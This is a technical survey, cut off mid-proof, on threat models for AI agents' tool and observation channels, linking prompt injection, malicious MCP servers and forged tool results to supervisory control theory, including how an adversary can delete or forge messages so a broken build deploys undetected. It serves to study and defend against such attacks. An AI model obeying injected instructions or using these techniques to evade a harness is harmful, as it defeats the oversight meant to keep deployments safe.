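# Threat models for compromised tool and observation channels of AI agents

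## AI agents, their tools and the messages between them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model produces only text. To read a file, run a test suite or release a new version of a program, it writes a request to use a tool, other software executes the request, and a report of the outcome comes back as text. After its first instruction, the agent learns about the world only through these messages. A threat model for the agent's tool and observation channels specifies which of them an adversary can delete, alter or insert, so that a designer can work out what they can still rely on during such an attack.

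Two fields of research are relevant. Control engineers have long studied how a supervising device that sees only part of what happens can keep a machine within its rules. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, trace this work back to about 1980. The field offers exact definitions and proofs about simplified models. Research on the security of language-model agents is much younger and mostly experimental. It has mainly studied prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in content the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

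### One turn of the loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents the agent's working cycle as an algorithm. The cycle begins when an event arrives, such as a message from the user. The runtime, the program that surrounds the model, combines stored memory, the session history and descriptions of the available tools into a system prompt. It starts a list of messages with this prompt and the user's request, passes the list to the model and appends the model's output. If the output contains a tool call, the runtime parses it, calls the tool and appends the result. The runtime then passes the longer list back to the model and repeats the cycle until the task is complete or the loop reaches its step limit.

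A user might ask an agent to release the new version of a program if it is ready. The model proposes running the tests. The runtime starts them on a build server, the server returns the line "all tests passed", and the runtime appends that line to the list of messages the model reads. On the next pass, the model proposes asking a reviewer for approval, although its only evidence about the tests is that line of text.

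Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, put the same cycle into symbols. At step t the model f draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on the user's prompt p, the trajectory Tr of earlier actions and observations, and the memory M:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

The environment E answers with a new state and an observation:

(Eₜ, obsₜ) = h(Eₜ₋₁, aₜ)

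The function h produces the state and the observation as a pair. The observation channel carries tool results and other reports about the environment to the agent or its supervisor. An adversary on this channel can break the pairing, so that the agent receives an observation that doesn't match the environment's actual state. The command channel, which control theory calls the control channel, carries a chosen action to the tool that executes it. An adversary there can change the action aₜ before h acts on it.

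Some designs check an agent's tool calls before executing them. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) describes an execution harness, trusted software that admits or refuses each tool call the model proposes. An interface translates the proposed text into a named action. A validator inspects the arguments, a stored record shows whether the action's preconditions hold, and a supervisor checks whether the action could lead to trouble later. The harness executes the call only if it passes all of these checks. Otherwise, it returns an error to the model, which may try again.

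The harness uses the result of an admitted call to update its record, and the runtime adds the same result to the message list as untrusted text. The observation channel therefore has two ends, and an adversary may reach only one of them. For example, if the harness reads only the pass or fail status of a test run, a hostile sentence in the test log can influence the model without changing the harness's record.

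### Where an adversary can sit

An adversary needs the least access when attacking the source of the content, where it is enough to write a web page, a bug report or a code comment that the agent will later read. The channels stay intact, since the tool correctly returns a file that contains hostile text. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) limits its threat model to this case, in which attackers work through untrusted inputs and the infrastructure functions as designed. In one scenario, an agent obeys comments in a proposed code change and triggers a workflow that deploys to production without proper approval. In a small experiment with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, instructions planted in repository files led to unsafe behaviour in nine of ten undefended runs.

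An adversary who controls the tool has far more power, because the tool both performs the action and reports on it, so it can do one thing and report another. Adversaries can gain this control through third-party extensions such as skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes programs that users install to extend an agent. Pirch and colleagues cite the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which documented hundreds of malicious skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw in February 2026.

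A tool's description is a separate position for an attacker, because it takes effect before the agent has called any tool. The runtime copies the description into the system prompt, and the model uses it to choose tools and fill in arguments. Many tools supply their descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. A malicious MCP server can therefore supply a deceptive description as well as deceptive results.

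An adversary on the network between the harness and a tool can withhold, replace or add messages in either direction without controlling either end. An API router may also sit between the agent and the company that runs its model, where it forwards requests and responses and can read both. Tool results pass through the router on their way to the model, and proposed calls pass through it on their way back, so a malicious router threatens both channels even if every tool connection is secure.

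*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources and extracts 284 distinct attacks on agentic systems. Attacks on tools, MCP and the action layer form the largest of its eight classes, although more papers dealt with prompt injection. These counts cover attacks that researchers have described, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone carries out each one. A more useful finding for threat modelling is that an attack often enters the system at one point and takes effect at another. For example, an adversary can plant an entry in an agent's memory during one session, and it takes effect when the agent recalls it in another.

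### False data and injected instructions

A message can mislead an agent by giving it orders or by telling it something untrue. Siu and colleagues define an indirect prompt injection as a case where the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined mixed trusted and untrusted data in a single context (the text the model reads at each step), which helps such attacks succeed.

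Suppose the tests fail and an adversary changes the returned line to "tests passed". The agent asks for approval, a reviewer who relies on the same line grants it, and a broken build goes into production. The agent followed only its user's instructions, so even perfect immunity to injected instructions would not have prevented this. A careful engineer with no other source of information would also have asked for approval. A filter for hostile instructions would not help either, because the forged line can match a genuine one character for character. Distinguishing them requires evidence from another source, such as a second test run over an independent path.

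Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, isolated this effect in data-analysis agents. Their proxy lets a tool run normally, then edits the result without changing the underlying table. In their example, Store B has the highest revenue, at $450,000, but the proxy returns Store A with the same amount. Because the amount is plausible, checking its size would not reveal the error. On 118 tasks, several kinds of false results like this lowered the success rate of GPT-based agents by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software framework around the model. Because the tasks use very small synthetic tables, the drop is good evidence that false data alone can do harm, but poor evidence of how often that would happen in a working deployment.

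The same weakness appears without any adversary. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a test environment with eight tools and nine types of injected fault, in which agents accepted faulty data on first contact, before any retry, and then invented answers. A guarantee against an adversary who can alter a given message also covers accidental corruption of that message. Good results under random faults give no comparable assurance against an adversary, who can wait for the one message on which a release depends.

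The safety proof for Gu and Zhu's harness holds even if the model is completely hijacked, because the harness checks every proposal against its own record. However, the proof assumes that an authenticated report of every relevant outside event reaches that record. Gu and Zhu note that their adversary acts on the proposer, while the adversary in the control-theory literature on attacks corrupts the channels between the supervisor and the system it controls.

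### What a threat model has to fix

Siu and colleagues describe attackers by their goals, background knowledge and capabilities. Proofs about message channels need a finer breakdown of capabilities, because a small change in what the adversary may do can reverse the result. The table lists six elements, each with one possible setting for the release agent.

| Element | What it settles | Example setting |
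|---|---|---|
| Location | Which messages the adversary can reach | The link that carries test results from the build server |
| Permitted operations | Whether it can delete, alter or insert, and for which events | Replace a failed result with a passed one, and nothing else |
| Knowledge | What it knows about the rules and the current state | The deployment rule, and each message as it passes |
| Budget | How many messages it can change, and how often | One replacement per run |
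| Goal | What counts as success | A build that failed its tests reaches production |
| Stealth | Whether it must stay undetected | Every delivered sequence must be one that an honest run could produce |

A security guarantee holds only for the places where the attacker is assumed to act and the operations the attacker is assumed to have. A defence that works under Goel's assumptions is not guaranteed to handle a forged test result, because those assumptions rule out forgery. *Supervisory Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks* (Wakaiki, Tabuada and Hespanha, 2017) assumes that observations can be forged. In its security example, a defence system reads logs from several sensors, one of which an attacker may have taken over, and the attacker can insert or remove that sensor's entries at will.

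The cautious assumption is that the adversary knows the supervisor's rules. Wakaiki and colleagues require a supervisor that succeeds even if the adversary knows its policy in advance. In their model, the adversary wins by getting either a forbidden action accepted or a permitted one rejected. For the release agent, an adversary who only wants to stop a legitimate release may find the second goal much easier, and a design that blocks everything on suspicion would let the adversary achieve it.

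The number of observations an adversary can corrupt can determine whether checking is worthwhile. Tao and Yin compare an adversary who corrupts one observation with one who may corrupt each of several. Repeating the task can bring in clean data against the first, but the second may corrupt the check as well. Tao and Yin call corruption silent if the result keeps the expected format, reports successful execution and could plausibly answer the question. The stealth setting in the table is stricter because it applies to the whole sequence of messages. For example, an approval that arrives before any test result might look normal by itself but still reveal the adversary.

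### Events, plants and supervisors

The control-theory vocabulary comes largely from *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham. A discrete event system changes state through abrupt occurrences, called events, at irregular moments, such as when a machine breaks down or a packet arrives. The simplest models ignore clock time and keep only the order of events.

Let Σ be a finite set of event labels. A string is a finite sequence of labels from Σ, and the empty string ε represents a history with no events. A language is any set of strings. The theory models the plant, which is the system under control, as the language L of all physically possible histories. Every beginning of a possible history is also possible, a property called prefix closure.

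An automaton compactly describes such a language. It has a set of states, an initial state, and a transition function that gives the next state for each event possible in the current one. Ramadge and Wonham's first example is a machine that can be idle, working or down. Starting a job takes it from idle to working, finishing the job returns it to idle, a breakdown takes it from working to down, and a repair returns it to idle. Every path through these states from idle produces a string of events, and the set of all these strings is the machine's language.

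A supervisor watches the events and, after each history, specifies which events may come next. The set Σ divides into controllable events, which the supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable events, which it must always leave enabled. The supervisor cannot force any event to occur. Wonham and colleagues explain that the name "supervisor" was meant to distinguish it from a conventional controller, which forces actions.

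For an AI agent, the plant includes everything that generates events: the model with its proposals, the tools, the human reviewers and the outside world. The harness acts as supervisor. Gu and Zhu class the agent's own tool calls, messages and memory writes as controllable, and tool outcomes, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents as uncontrollable. For example, a harness can refuse to start a test run, but it cannot stop the tests from failing once they are running, and discarding the report would not fix the build. A safe supervisor must therefore be ready for every outcome that can follow an action it allows.

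This requirement has an exact form. Let K be a prefix-closed set of permitted histories within L, and let Σᵤ be the uncontrollable events. K is controllable if

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

If an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted history, the history that includes that event must also be permitted. The rule "no deployment during a freeze" can meet this requirement because a supervisor can refuse the deployment. The rule "no freeze after a deployment" does not meet it if incidents can still occur after the deployment.

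A supervisor can often keep a system safe trivially, by refusing every controllable event. The goal in the theory is therefore a maximally permissive supervisor, which refuses nothing that another safe supervisor of the same kind could allow. The system should also be nonblocking, meaning that a run can always still be finished.

Wonham and colleagues model a supervisor's partial observation as a channel that passes some events unchanged and erases the others. P(w) is what the supervisor sees after history w. Observability means that histories that look the same never require different decisions. If P(w) = P(w′) for two permitted histories, any event permitted after w must also be permitted after w′ if it is possible there.

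### The release agent as an automaton

A simplified version of Gu and Zhu's release agent needs five events: test_ok, test_fail, approve, freeze and deploy. Only deploy is controllable. Deployment requires an approval and no freeze in force.

Each run concerns one release. The tests produce a single result, after which a reviewer may approve once. A freeze, the company's response to an incident, can arrive at any time before deployment and lasts for the rest of the run. Without supervision deploy is possible at every point, because the deployment service would accept the command, and it ends the run. (Gu and Zhu's fuller model splits deployment into two steps, since an incident can overtake a rollout that has already begun.)

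The supervisor needs three states to enforce the rule: waiting, approved and frozen. It starts in waiting, moves to approved on approve, and moves to frozen on freeze from either of the other states, where it stays. Test results leave its state unchanged. It enables deploy only in the approved state. Honest channels deliver every event unaltered and in order before the next decision, and the agent has no route to the deployment service except through the harness. Under those conditions the supervisor behaves as follows:

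| History so far | Is deploy enabled? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| test_ok | No | No approval yet |
| test_ok, approve | Yes | Approval given, no freeze |
| test_fail, approve | Yes | The rule does not mention tests |
| test_ok, approve, freeze | No | A freeze is in force |
| freeze, test_ok, approve | No | The later approval does not lift the freeze |

Sixteen histories can precede deploy in this plant, and the rule permits deploy after only two of them. The rule is controllable because only deploy can break it and the supervisor can refuse deploy. It is also nonblocking if handing a frozen release back to the user counts as a finished run. Gu and Zhu treat abstention and escalation to a human the same way. The third row of the table shows a limit of the rule itself. Test results affect deployment only through the reviewer, so an adversary who changes test_fail to test_ok can get a broken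 build released without breaking the rule.

Suppose the channel erases freeze, perhaps because nobody connected the incident system to the harness. The supervisor then sees "test_ok, approve" after four histories: one without a freeze, and three in which the freeze came before the test result, between the result and the approval, or after the approval. Deployment is permitted only after the first, so observability fails. The supervisor must either enable deploy and sometimes release during a freeze, or disable it and block every legitimate release. Erasing the test results instead would not affect enforcement of the rule, because no decision about deploy depends on them. An adversary who can delete the freeze message creates the same ambiguity, and can also choose the runs on which to delete it.

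## Formal descriptions of deleted, altered and inserted messages

The function P gives exactly one observation for each true history. It cannot describe an adversary who deletes the freeze message on some runs but not others, since the same history can then produce two observations. Formal attack models therefore assign each true history the set of all strings the adversary could deliver in its place. The notations for this set differ in what they can express, so a poor choice of notation may leave out a real attack or describe an adversary far stronger than the real one.

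### Set-valued maps

Wakaiki and colleagues use the most general notation. Let Δ be the set of symbols the supervisor can observe, Δ* the set of all finite strings of those symbols, and 2^(Δ*) the collection of all sets of such strings. An observation attack is a map

A : Δ* → 2^(Δ*)

After history w, an honest channel would deliver P(w), and the adversary can deliver any member of A(P(w)). The map A_id(y) = {y} means there is no attack. The sets A(y) can be arbitrary, so a designer can express any rule that relates the true string to the delivered one. For example, A(y) could contain every string that differs from y in at most one place. However, A has infinitely many inputs, so a program can use it only if some compact rule generates the sets.

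Wakaiki and colleagues supply such a rule for an adversary who can insert and delete certain symbols without limit. Let α be the set of vulnerable symbols. The symbol-removal map R¬α erases every symbol in α from a string and keeps the rest in order. The attack is then

A_α(u) = { v ∈ Δ* : R¬α(u) = R¬α(v) }

The adversary can deliver v in place of the true string u if the two are identical after all vulnerable symbols are removed. Suppose the set of vulnerable symbols, α, contains only freeze, and u is "test_ok, freeze, approve". Removing freeze leaves "test_ok, approve", so the adversary can deliver that string instead. It can also insert extra freezes and deliver "freeze, test_ok, freeze, freeze, approve", which reduces to the same string.

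This rule is symmetric, so an adversary who can turn u into v can also turn v into u. An adversary who can delete freeze messages can therefore also forge them. That fits the compromised security log in Wakaiki and colleagues' example, but it poorly describes an attacker who can only block a connection. The rule also handles replacement crudely, because to let the adversary report test_fail as test_ok, the designer must put both labels in α, and the adversary can then erase every test result or invent any number of them.

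Designers often suspect that one of several components is compromised without knowing which. Wakaiki and colleagues represent this with a set of maps, one for each possibility. If their security example has M logs, each recording one kind of exploit, the set contains A_id and M other maps, each with a single vulnerable symbol. This adversary is weaker than one described by a single map with all M symbols in α, because it can tamper with only one log in any one run.

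Ordinary automata can model these attacks. The designer models insertion of a symbol by adding a loop with that label at every state, and deletion by making the original transition unobservable. Each suspect has its own copy of the plant, and a hidden first step selects the copy. In the exploit example, the copies raise the number of states from order M to order M².

### Replacement languages

*Deterministic and Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks event by event, using a model called ALTER (Attack Language for Transition-basEd Replacement). The designer marks some observable events as attackable and gives each attackable event σ an attack language A_σ, which is a set of strings. When σ occurs, the adversary may report any string in A_σ in its place.

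The familiar attacks are special cases:

- If A_σ contains the empty string ε, the adversary can delete σ.
- If it contains a different label β, the adversary can replace σ with β.
- If it contains σβ or βσ, the adversary can insert β after or before σ.
- If it contains every string of observable events, the adversary can report anything at all, which Lin and colleagues call an all-out attack.

The set must also contain σ itself if the adversary is free to leave the report alone. For a history w = σ₁σ₂…σₙ, the deliverable strings are

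Θ(w) = L₁L₂…Lₙ

where Lₖ is A_σₖ if σₖ is attackable and {σₖ} if it is not. Writing the sets side by side means choosing one string from each and joining the choices in order. If the supervisor cannot observe some events even without an attack, P then erases those from the result.

Suppose the release agent's tests fail and the company then declares a freeze, so the true string is "test_fail, freeze". The adversary can report test_fail as test_ok and can delete freeze:

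A_test_fail = {test_fail, test_ok}
A_freeze = {freeze, ε}

Two choices for each event give four deliverable strings.

| Delivered string | What the adversary did | What the supervisor would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| test_fail, freeze | Nothing | The tests failed and a freeze is in force |
| test_fail | Deleted the freeze | The tests failed and there is no freeze |
| test_ok, freeze | Replaced the test result | The tests passed and a freeze is in force |
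| test_ok | Replaced the result and deleted the freeze | The tests passed and there is no freeze |

The last string looks like a healthy run awaiting approval. If a reviewer who reads the same record approves the release, the supervisor sees "test_ok, approve" and enables deploy. The true history is "test_fail, freeze, approve", so a broken build can be deployed during a freeze. Deleting the freeze is enough to break the deployment rule, and replacing the test result helps the adversary get the reviewer's approval. An honest run could have produced any of the four strings, so a monitor that checks only whether the sequence is possible would not detect the attack.

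The same event may need different attack languages at different points, so Lin and colleagues assign a language to each transition (a starting state, an event and a resulting state). Suppose the adversary gains access to the incident system only when a reviewer approves the release. The designer would assign {freeze} to a freeze before approval and {freeze, ε} to a freeze after it. These are already separate transitions in the plant's automaton, because its states have to record whether the reviewer has approved.

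Fei Wang, Komenda and Lin (2023), in *Coordination Control of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks*, call an attack static if each event has one language throughout and dynamic if the language varies. They model a dynamic attack by combining the plant with an automaton that tracks what the adversary has observed. In their example, the adversary always inserts c when it reports event d, giving "cd" in one state of this automaton and "dc" in another.

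They also show how to build an automaton for the attacked plant by replacing each attackable transition with a small automaton that generates its attack language. In the release agent, the freeze transition would become two parallel paths to the same state, one labelled freeze and one labelled ε. The plant moves to the frozen state on both paths, because the adversary has changed only the report.

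The size of an attack language depends on how much the designer knows about the adversary. Lin and colleagues recommend assuming an all-out attack when the designer knows nothing, and using smaller languages when the designer knows, for example, that the adversary must avoid detection. Larger languages cover more adversaries but make it less likely that any supervisor can enforce the desired rule. For an agent, the designer has to base the languages on facts about the deployment, such as who can write to the incident system. Later proofs won't reveal a mistake in the languages because they assume the languages are correct.

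### Separate labels for insertions and deletions

Another notation labels the adversary's actions. The label del(e) means that e happened and the adversary suppressed the report, and ins(e) means that the adversary reported e although it had not happened. A single string then records both what happened in an attacked run and what the supervisor received. Replacing each del(e) with e and erasing every ins(e) recovers what happened. Erasing every del(e) and replacing each ins(e) with e gives what the supervisor received.

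The most harmful delivery in the worked example is

del(test_fail), ins(test_ok), del(freeze)

The true history is "test_fail, freeze", but the supervisor receives "test_ok". The labelled string is an ordinary string of events, so standard automata methods apply to it, and the designer can treat the adversary as part of the plant.

Without restrictions, however, the labels describe a stronger adversary than the worked example allows. It could insert test_ok and also let test_fail through, or delete test_fail and send nothing. To model pure replacement, the designer needs to add an automaton in which del(test_fail) and ins(test_ok) occur only together and in that order.

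*Synthesis of Covert Sensor Attacks in Networked Discrete-Event Systems with Non-FIFO Channels* (Tai, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses a related scheme, with one mark for genuine messages entering the channel and another for messages sent by the adversary. When an attackable event occurs, the adversary takes over its delivery. It may send nothing, the original event, a different event or several events, up to a limit U, and a stop event ends its turn. If the adversary can observe an event but cannot tamper with it, the genuine message enters the channel first and counts towards the limit, so the adversary can add at most U − 1 messages. If the adversary cannot observe the event, it has no chance to act.

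### Transducers and memory

In ALTER, each choice is independent of what the adversary has already done. Suppose the adversary in the worked example can make only one change per run. The set should then contain the first three strings in the table but not "test_ok", which takes two changes. No choice of attack languages produces this set. A_test_fail must contain both test_fail and test_ok because the adversary may replace the test result, and A_freeze must contain both freeze and ε because it may instead delete the freeze. The formula for Θ then combines test_ok with ε, which gives the excluded string "test_ok".

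A finite-state transducer, an automaton that reads one string and writes another, solves this because its states give the attack a memory. Each transition has an input label and an output label, either of which may be empty. When several transitions fit the same input, the adversary may take any of them. The following transducer describes the adversary limited to one change.

| Current state | Reads | Writes | Next state |
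|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | Any event | The same event | Unused |
| Unused | test_fail | test_ok | Unused becomes used |
| Unused | freeze | Nothing | Unused becomes used |
| Used | Any event | The same event | Used |

After replacing the test result, the adversary is in the used state and must pass on the freeze. A budget of B changes requires B + 1 states.

*Attack-Resilient Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Yu Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic, 2019) uses transducers to model attacks on both observations and commands. The transducer includes every move that the compromised components make possible, which may be more than the real adversary can do, so the designer does not have to predict the adversary's moves. The paper also models limits on frequency, such as at most f attacks in any window of l steps, and gives an automaton that permits one attack every three steps. Such limits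 arise when a system has the resources to authenticate only some of its messages and the adversary can forge the rest.

Transducers can also be combined in series or in parallel. If a compromised tool sends its results through a compromised router, the output of the first transducer becomes the input of the second. Yu Wang and colleagues call this serial composition and give an algorithm that merges the two transducers into one. In their parallel composition, the adversary selects one of several transducers at the start, which suits a designer who does not know which component is compromised.

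Transducers can also express the narrower notations. A one-state transducer reproduces A_α by copying safe symbols, reading vulnerable symbols without writing them, and writing vulnerable symbols without reading anything. An ALTER model can also be written as a transducer if finite automata can generate its attack languages. The narrower notations are still useful because they can be easier to analyse. For example, Wakaiki and colleagues can reuse existing tests for systems without an adversary when they work with A_α.

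### Insertion into silence, replay and delay

An agent often receives nothing for a while, for example when a reviewer is considering a release, and an adversary on the network could send a forged approval during that time. The notations represent this case differently, and they also differ on replay, reordering and limits.

| Notation | Insertion before any event | Replay of earlier messages | Reordering | Limit on changes per run |
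|---|---|---|---|---|
| General set-valued map | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symbol-removal attack A_α | Yes, for symbols in α | Only as part of unlimited insertion | Symbols in α can move anywhere | No |
| ALTER | No | Recordings of a fixed length, if languages depend on the transition | Optional swaps also permit losses and duplicates | No, only a limit per event |
| ins(e) and del(e) with a finite automaton | Yes | Recordings of bounded length | Within a bounded delay | Yes |
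| Finite-state transducer | Yes | Recordings of bounded length | Within a bounded delay | Yes |

ALTER does not allow the adversary to insert a message when nothing has happened, because every inserted message has to accompany an attackable event. Θ(ε) therefore contains only ε. In this respect, even the all-out attack is weaker than the Dolev–Yao adversary of protocol analysis, who controls the network and can send a message at any time. A designer can remove this limitation by adding an observable clock event to the plant and letting the adversary attach a forged approval to a tick.

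Like ALTER, the model of Tai and colleagues lets the adversary send messages only after it observes an event. A transducer can instead have a transition that reads nothing and writes "approve". In the closed loop of Yu Wang and colleagues, however, the plant's steps determine the timing, so even this forged message arrives with a step of the plant.

In the replay attack of Yu Wang and colleagues, the adversary records the beginning of a string and then replaces everything that follows with repetitions of the recording. If an agent runs its tests three times and the true results are "test_ok, test_fail, test_fail", an adversary who recorded the first result can deliver "test_ok, test_ok, test_ok". The transducer stores the recording in its states, so it can represent only recordings up to some fixed length N. Yu Wang and colleagues note that finite-state transducers cannot represent replay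 with unlimited memory. This may matter little for an agent with a step limit, because the limit also bounds the number of messages the adversary can record.

To reorder messages, the adversary must hold one back. A transducer can read test_fail, write nothing and move to a state that records the withheld result. When it then reads freeze, it writes "freeze, test_fail". In ALTER, the designer could try to allow this swap by adding ε to the language of test_fail and "freeze, test_fail" to the language of freeze. Because the two choices are independent, the adversary could then also drop the test result or deliver it twice.

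None of these string models represents how long a message takes to arrive. Tai and colleagues add a tick event to mark the passage of time. The state of their observation channel is a collection of messages, each with a counter for its remaining time. The channel may deliver these messages in any order, even without an attack. Each tick lowers all the counters by one, and once a counter reaches zero, the channel must deliver that message before the next tick.

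This realism makes the model much larger. If at most N_f events occur per tick, the adversary can send U messages per event and the maximum delay is Δ_o ticks, the channel may hold N_f·U·(Δ_o + 1) messages. With four event labels, one event per tick, U = 2 and a maximum delay of one tick, the channel may hold four messages and has up to 495 possible states. Tai and colleagues also point out that a supervisor built to tolerate reordering caused by ordinary delay is already immune to some false sequences, but that such reordering makes it harder for a monitor to tell whether a strange order comes from delay or from an attack.

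Set-valued maps do not track which messages the adversary has already delivered. In the worked example, the adversary may deliver test_ok after test_fail. After the freeze, the set contains "test_fail, freeze", although the adversary can no longer withdraw the test_ok it has sent. A supervisor analysis that picks a new member of the set after every event may therefore include runs that no real adversary could cause. Fei Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their upper bound on the attacked system's behaviour can contain impossible runs. Including these runs is safe when the goal is to exclude forbidden behaviour, but it could lead a designer to reject a supervisor that would have worked.

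### Attacks on the command channel

After each observation, the supervisor issues a command γ, which is the set of events that it currently enables. Lin and colleagues write Σ_c^a for the controllable events whose permission the adversary can change. The plant may then receive any command in

Δ(γ) = { (γ − γ′) ∪ γ″ : γ′ ⊆ Σ_c^a and γ″ ⊆ Σ_c^a }

The adversary disables allowed events by removing the set γ′ and enables refused events by adding the set γ″. If the supervisor issues S(v) after observing v, the plant may receive any command in the set Sᵃ(v) = Δ(S(v)).

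The adversary can remove all the attackable events and then add back any selection of them. Δ(γ) therefore contains every combination of attackable events, whatever the supervisor decided about them. With k attackable events, the plant may receive 2ᵏ commands. In the release agent, only deploy is controllable. If deploy is also attackable, the plant may receive a command with or without it after every history. The supervisor's decisions then have no effect on what the adversary can achieve, even if every observation is genuine.

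This is too pessimistic for an adversary who can block commands but cannot forge them. A designer can describe that adversary by keeping only the removals:

Δ_block(γ) = { γ − γ′ : γ′ ⊆ Σ_c^a }

If the agent's observations have not been tampered with, an adversary that can only delete commands can prevent every release but cannot cause a forbidden one. This distinction matters in practice because someone who can interrupt a network connection may lack the credentials to send a valid command to the deployment service.

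Events in these sets are labels without arguments. If an adversary changes "deploy build 41" to "deploy build 42", the label "deploy" stays the same, so the model doesn't represent the attack. To represent it, the designer needs a separate event for each build, or at least for approved and unapproved builds. The adversary can then remove one event from the command and add the other. The transducers of Yu Wang and colleagues can represent the same attack directly by rewriting one command as another.

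Delay can also make a genuine command harmful. In the model of Tai and colleagues, the plant stores the commands it receives and uses the earliest one that enables a currently possible event. If a release agent worked this way, a deployment permission issued before a freeze could still be stored when the freeze began. The deployment service would need to check that the permission was still valid, even with no adversary on the channel.

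### Adversaries assumed in agent papers

Recent papers on language-model agents seldom use control-theory notation, but most of their assumptions have a counterpart in it. Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026), in *PIPES*, study an adversary who controls one component of one tool result. If oₜ is the result at step t, f the component and p the attacker's text, the agent receives

õₜ = oₜ[f ← p]

The new text must have the same data type as the original, and everything else stays fixed. In the running example, an agent looks for the highest-rated restaurant. The attacker's restaurant is rated 3.9 and a competitor is rated 4.5. The attacker cannot edit the rating, but it can write in its own tags field that the platform rating is 4.9. If the agent believes the tag, it orders from the attacker's restaurant.

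In ALTER, this adversary has one attackable transition and can only replace messages. The difficulty is the size of the attack language, because p can be almost any text. A designer can reduce it by treating all texts with the same status field as one event. This works for a harness that reads only that field, but it is much less reliable for the language model, which reads the whole text and may respond differently to two texts in the same group.

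*Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an adversary with more access and an explicit budget. The adversary compromises the tool channels of one agent in a team, reads that agent's tool requests and results, and can replace at most B results during the run. It cannot read the messages between agents. The experiments set B to 3, which corresponds to a transducer that counts to three. In a run with 20 tool results, the adversary can place up to three replacements in 1,351 ways, so much of the attack consists of choosing when to make them.

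Goel's adversary leaves both channels intact, so the matching observation attack is A_id. The plant should include the attacker's writing of hostile content as an uncontrollable event. A supervisor could pass every test for resistance to channel attacks and still have no rule about what the agent may do after reading such content.

Gu and Zhu combine a completely hijacked model with authenticated reports to the harness, which gives the last two rows of the table below. A hijacked model can propose deploy repeatedly, but the harness can refuse each time, so full control of the agent is not a command-channel attack in the sense of Δ(γ). An adversary with deploy in Σ_c^a acts after the harness has decided and can reverse the refusal.

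The adversaries in these papers therefore cannot all be ranked from weak to strong. For example, Gu and Zhu's proof covers an attacker who hijacks the model, but not one who replaces a single field that the harness uses for its record.

| Adversary assumed | Paper | What the adversary can change | What stays outside its control | Closest formal description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One field of a result | Kariyappa and colleagues | One field or region of text in one tool result | The rest of the result, earlier messages, the user's request and the tool definitions | A replacement language on one transition |
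| A budget of replaced results | Yan and colleagues | Up to B tool results sent to one agent | Messages between agents and the agents' internal states | A transducer that counts to B |
| Text added to untrusted content | Goel | Files, code comments and other inputs that the agent later reads | The tools and the delivery of their results | A_id, with the attacker's writing as an uncontrollable event |
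| Untampered delivery | Gu and Zhu | Nothing on the path to the harness's record | Authenticated reports of relevant outside events | A_id on the harness's observation channel |
| Full control of the agent | Gu and Zhu | Every proposal the model makes | The harness, its record and the execution of admitted calls | Arbitrary proposals within the plant, with Σ_c^a empty |

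## When a rule can still be enforced on corrupted observations

Once a designer has specified what the adversary can deliver, they can work out whether any supervisor could still enforce a given rule. Wakaiki and colleagues solve this problem exactly for attacks on observations. Their supervisor is a function f that maps each delivered string y to f(y), the set of events it enables next, which must include every uncontrollable event. The designer lists the possible attacks in a set 𝒜, and the supervisor must enforce the rule under all of them without being told which one is occurring.

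### The smallest and largest languages

Without an attack, a supervisor and a plant together produce a single language. Under attack, the supervisor may enable an event after one delivery and refuse it after another, even though the true history is the same. Wakaiki and colleagues therefore define two languages for each supervisor f and attack A. Both contain the empty history. The history wσ, which is w followed by the event σ, belongs to the largest language L_max if w belongs to L_max, σ is physically possible after w, and

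σ ∈ f(y) for at least one y ∈ A(P(w))

The smallest language L_min has the same definition, except that σ must belong to f(y) for every y in A(P(w)). L_max therefore contains every history the adversary can get accepted, and L_min contains every history that is accepted whatever the adversary does.

If an adversary can delete freeze messages, the release agent's three-state supervisor still allows every deployment the rule permits, because those runs contain no freeze to delete. L_min is therefore the intended language, in which deploy can follow two histories. In L_max, deploy can also follow six histories that contain both an approval and a freeze, because the adversary can hide the freeze in each of them, making eight histories in all. If the adversary can only forge freezes, L_max matches the rule, but L_min contains no deployments, because the adversary can stop any of them.

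A supervisor enforces a language K exactly if

L_min = L_max = K for every attack A in 𝒜

The adversary then has no influence on which histories the supervisor accepts.

### The condition for exact enforcement

Wakaiki and colleagues prove that, for a nonempty, prefix-closed K, such a supervisor exists if and only if K is controllable and observable under the attack set. Controllability has its usual meaning. Observability under attack is a condition on any permitted histories w and w′ and any attacks A and A′ in the set. If A(P(w)) and A′(P(w′)) share a string, the two histories must not require different decisions, meaning that K must not permit an event after w and forbid it after w′ when the event is possible after w′. If A_id is the only attack in the set, this is ordinary observability.

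The two attacks in this definition can differ because the supervisor isn't told which adversary is present. It has to allow for the possibility that two different histories, each corrupted by a different adversary, produce the same observations.

Both conditions are necessary. Suppose a supervisor enforces K exactly. It cannot disable uncontrollable events, so K must permit any that can occur after a permitted history, which makes K controllable. If observability fails, the supervisor can receive the same string y after w under attack A and after w′ under attack A′, even though K permits σ after w and forbids it after w′. The supervisor has to make the same decision about σ in both cases. Enabling σ allows a forbidden event after w′, and disabling it blocks a permitted event after w, so the supervisor cannot enforce K exactly.

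The proof in the other direction constructs a supervisor. Writing Σ_c for the controllable events, it uses

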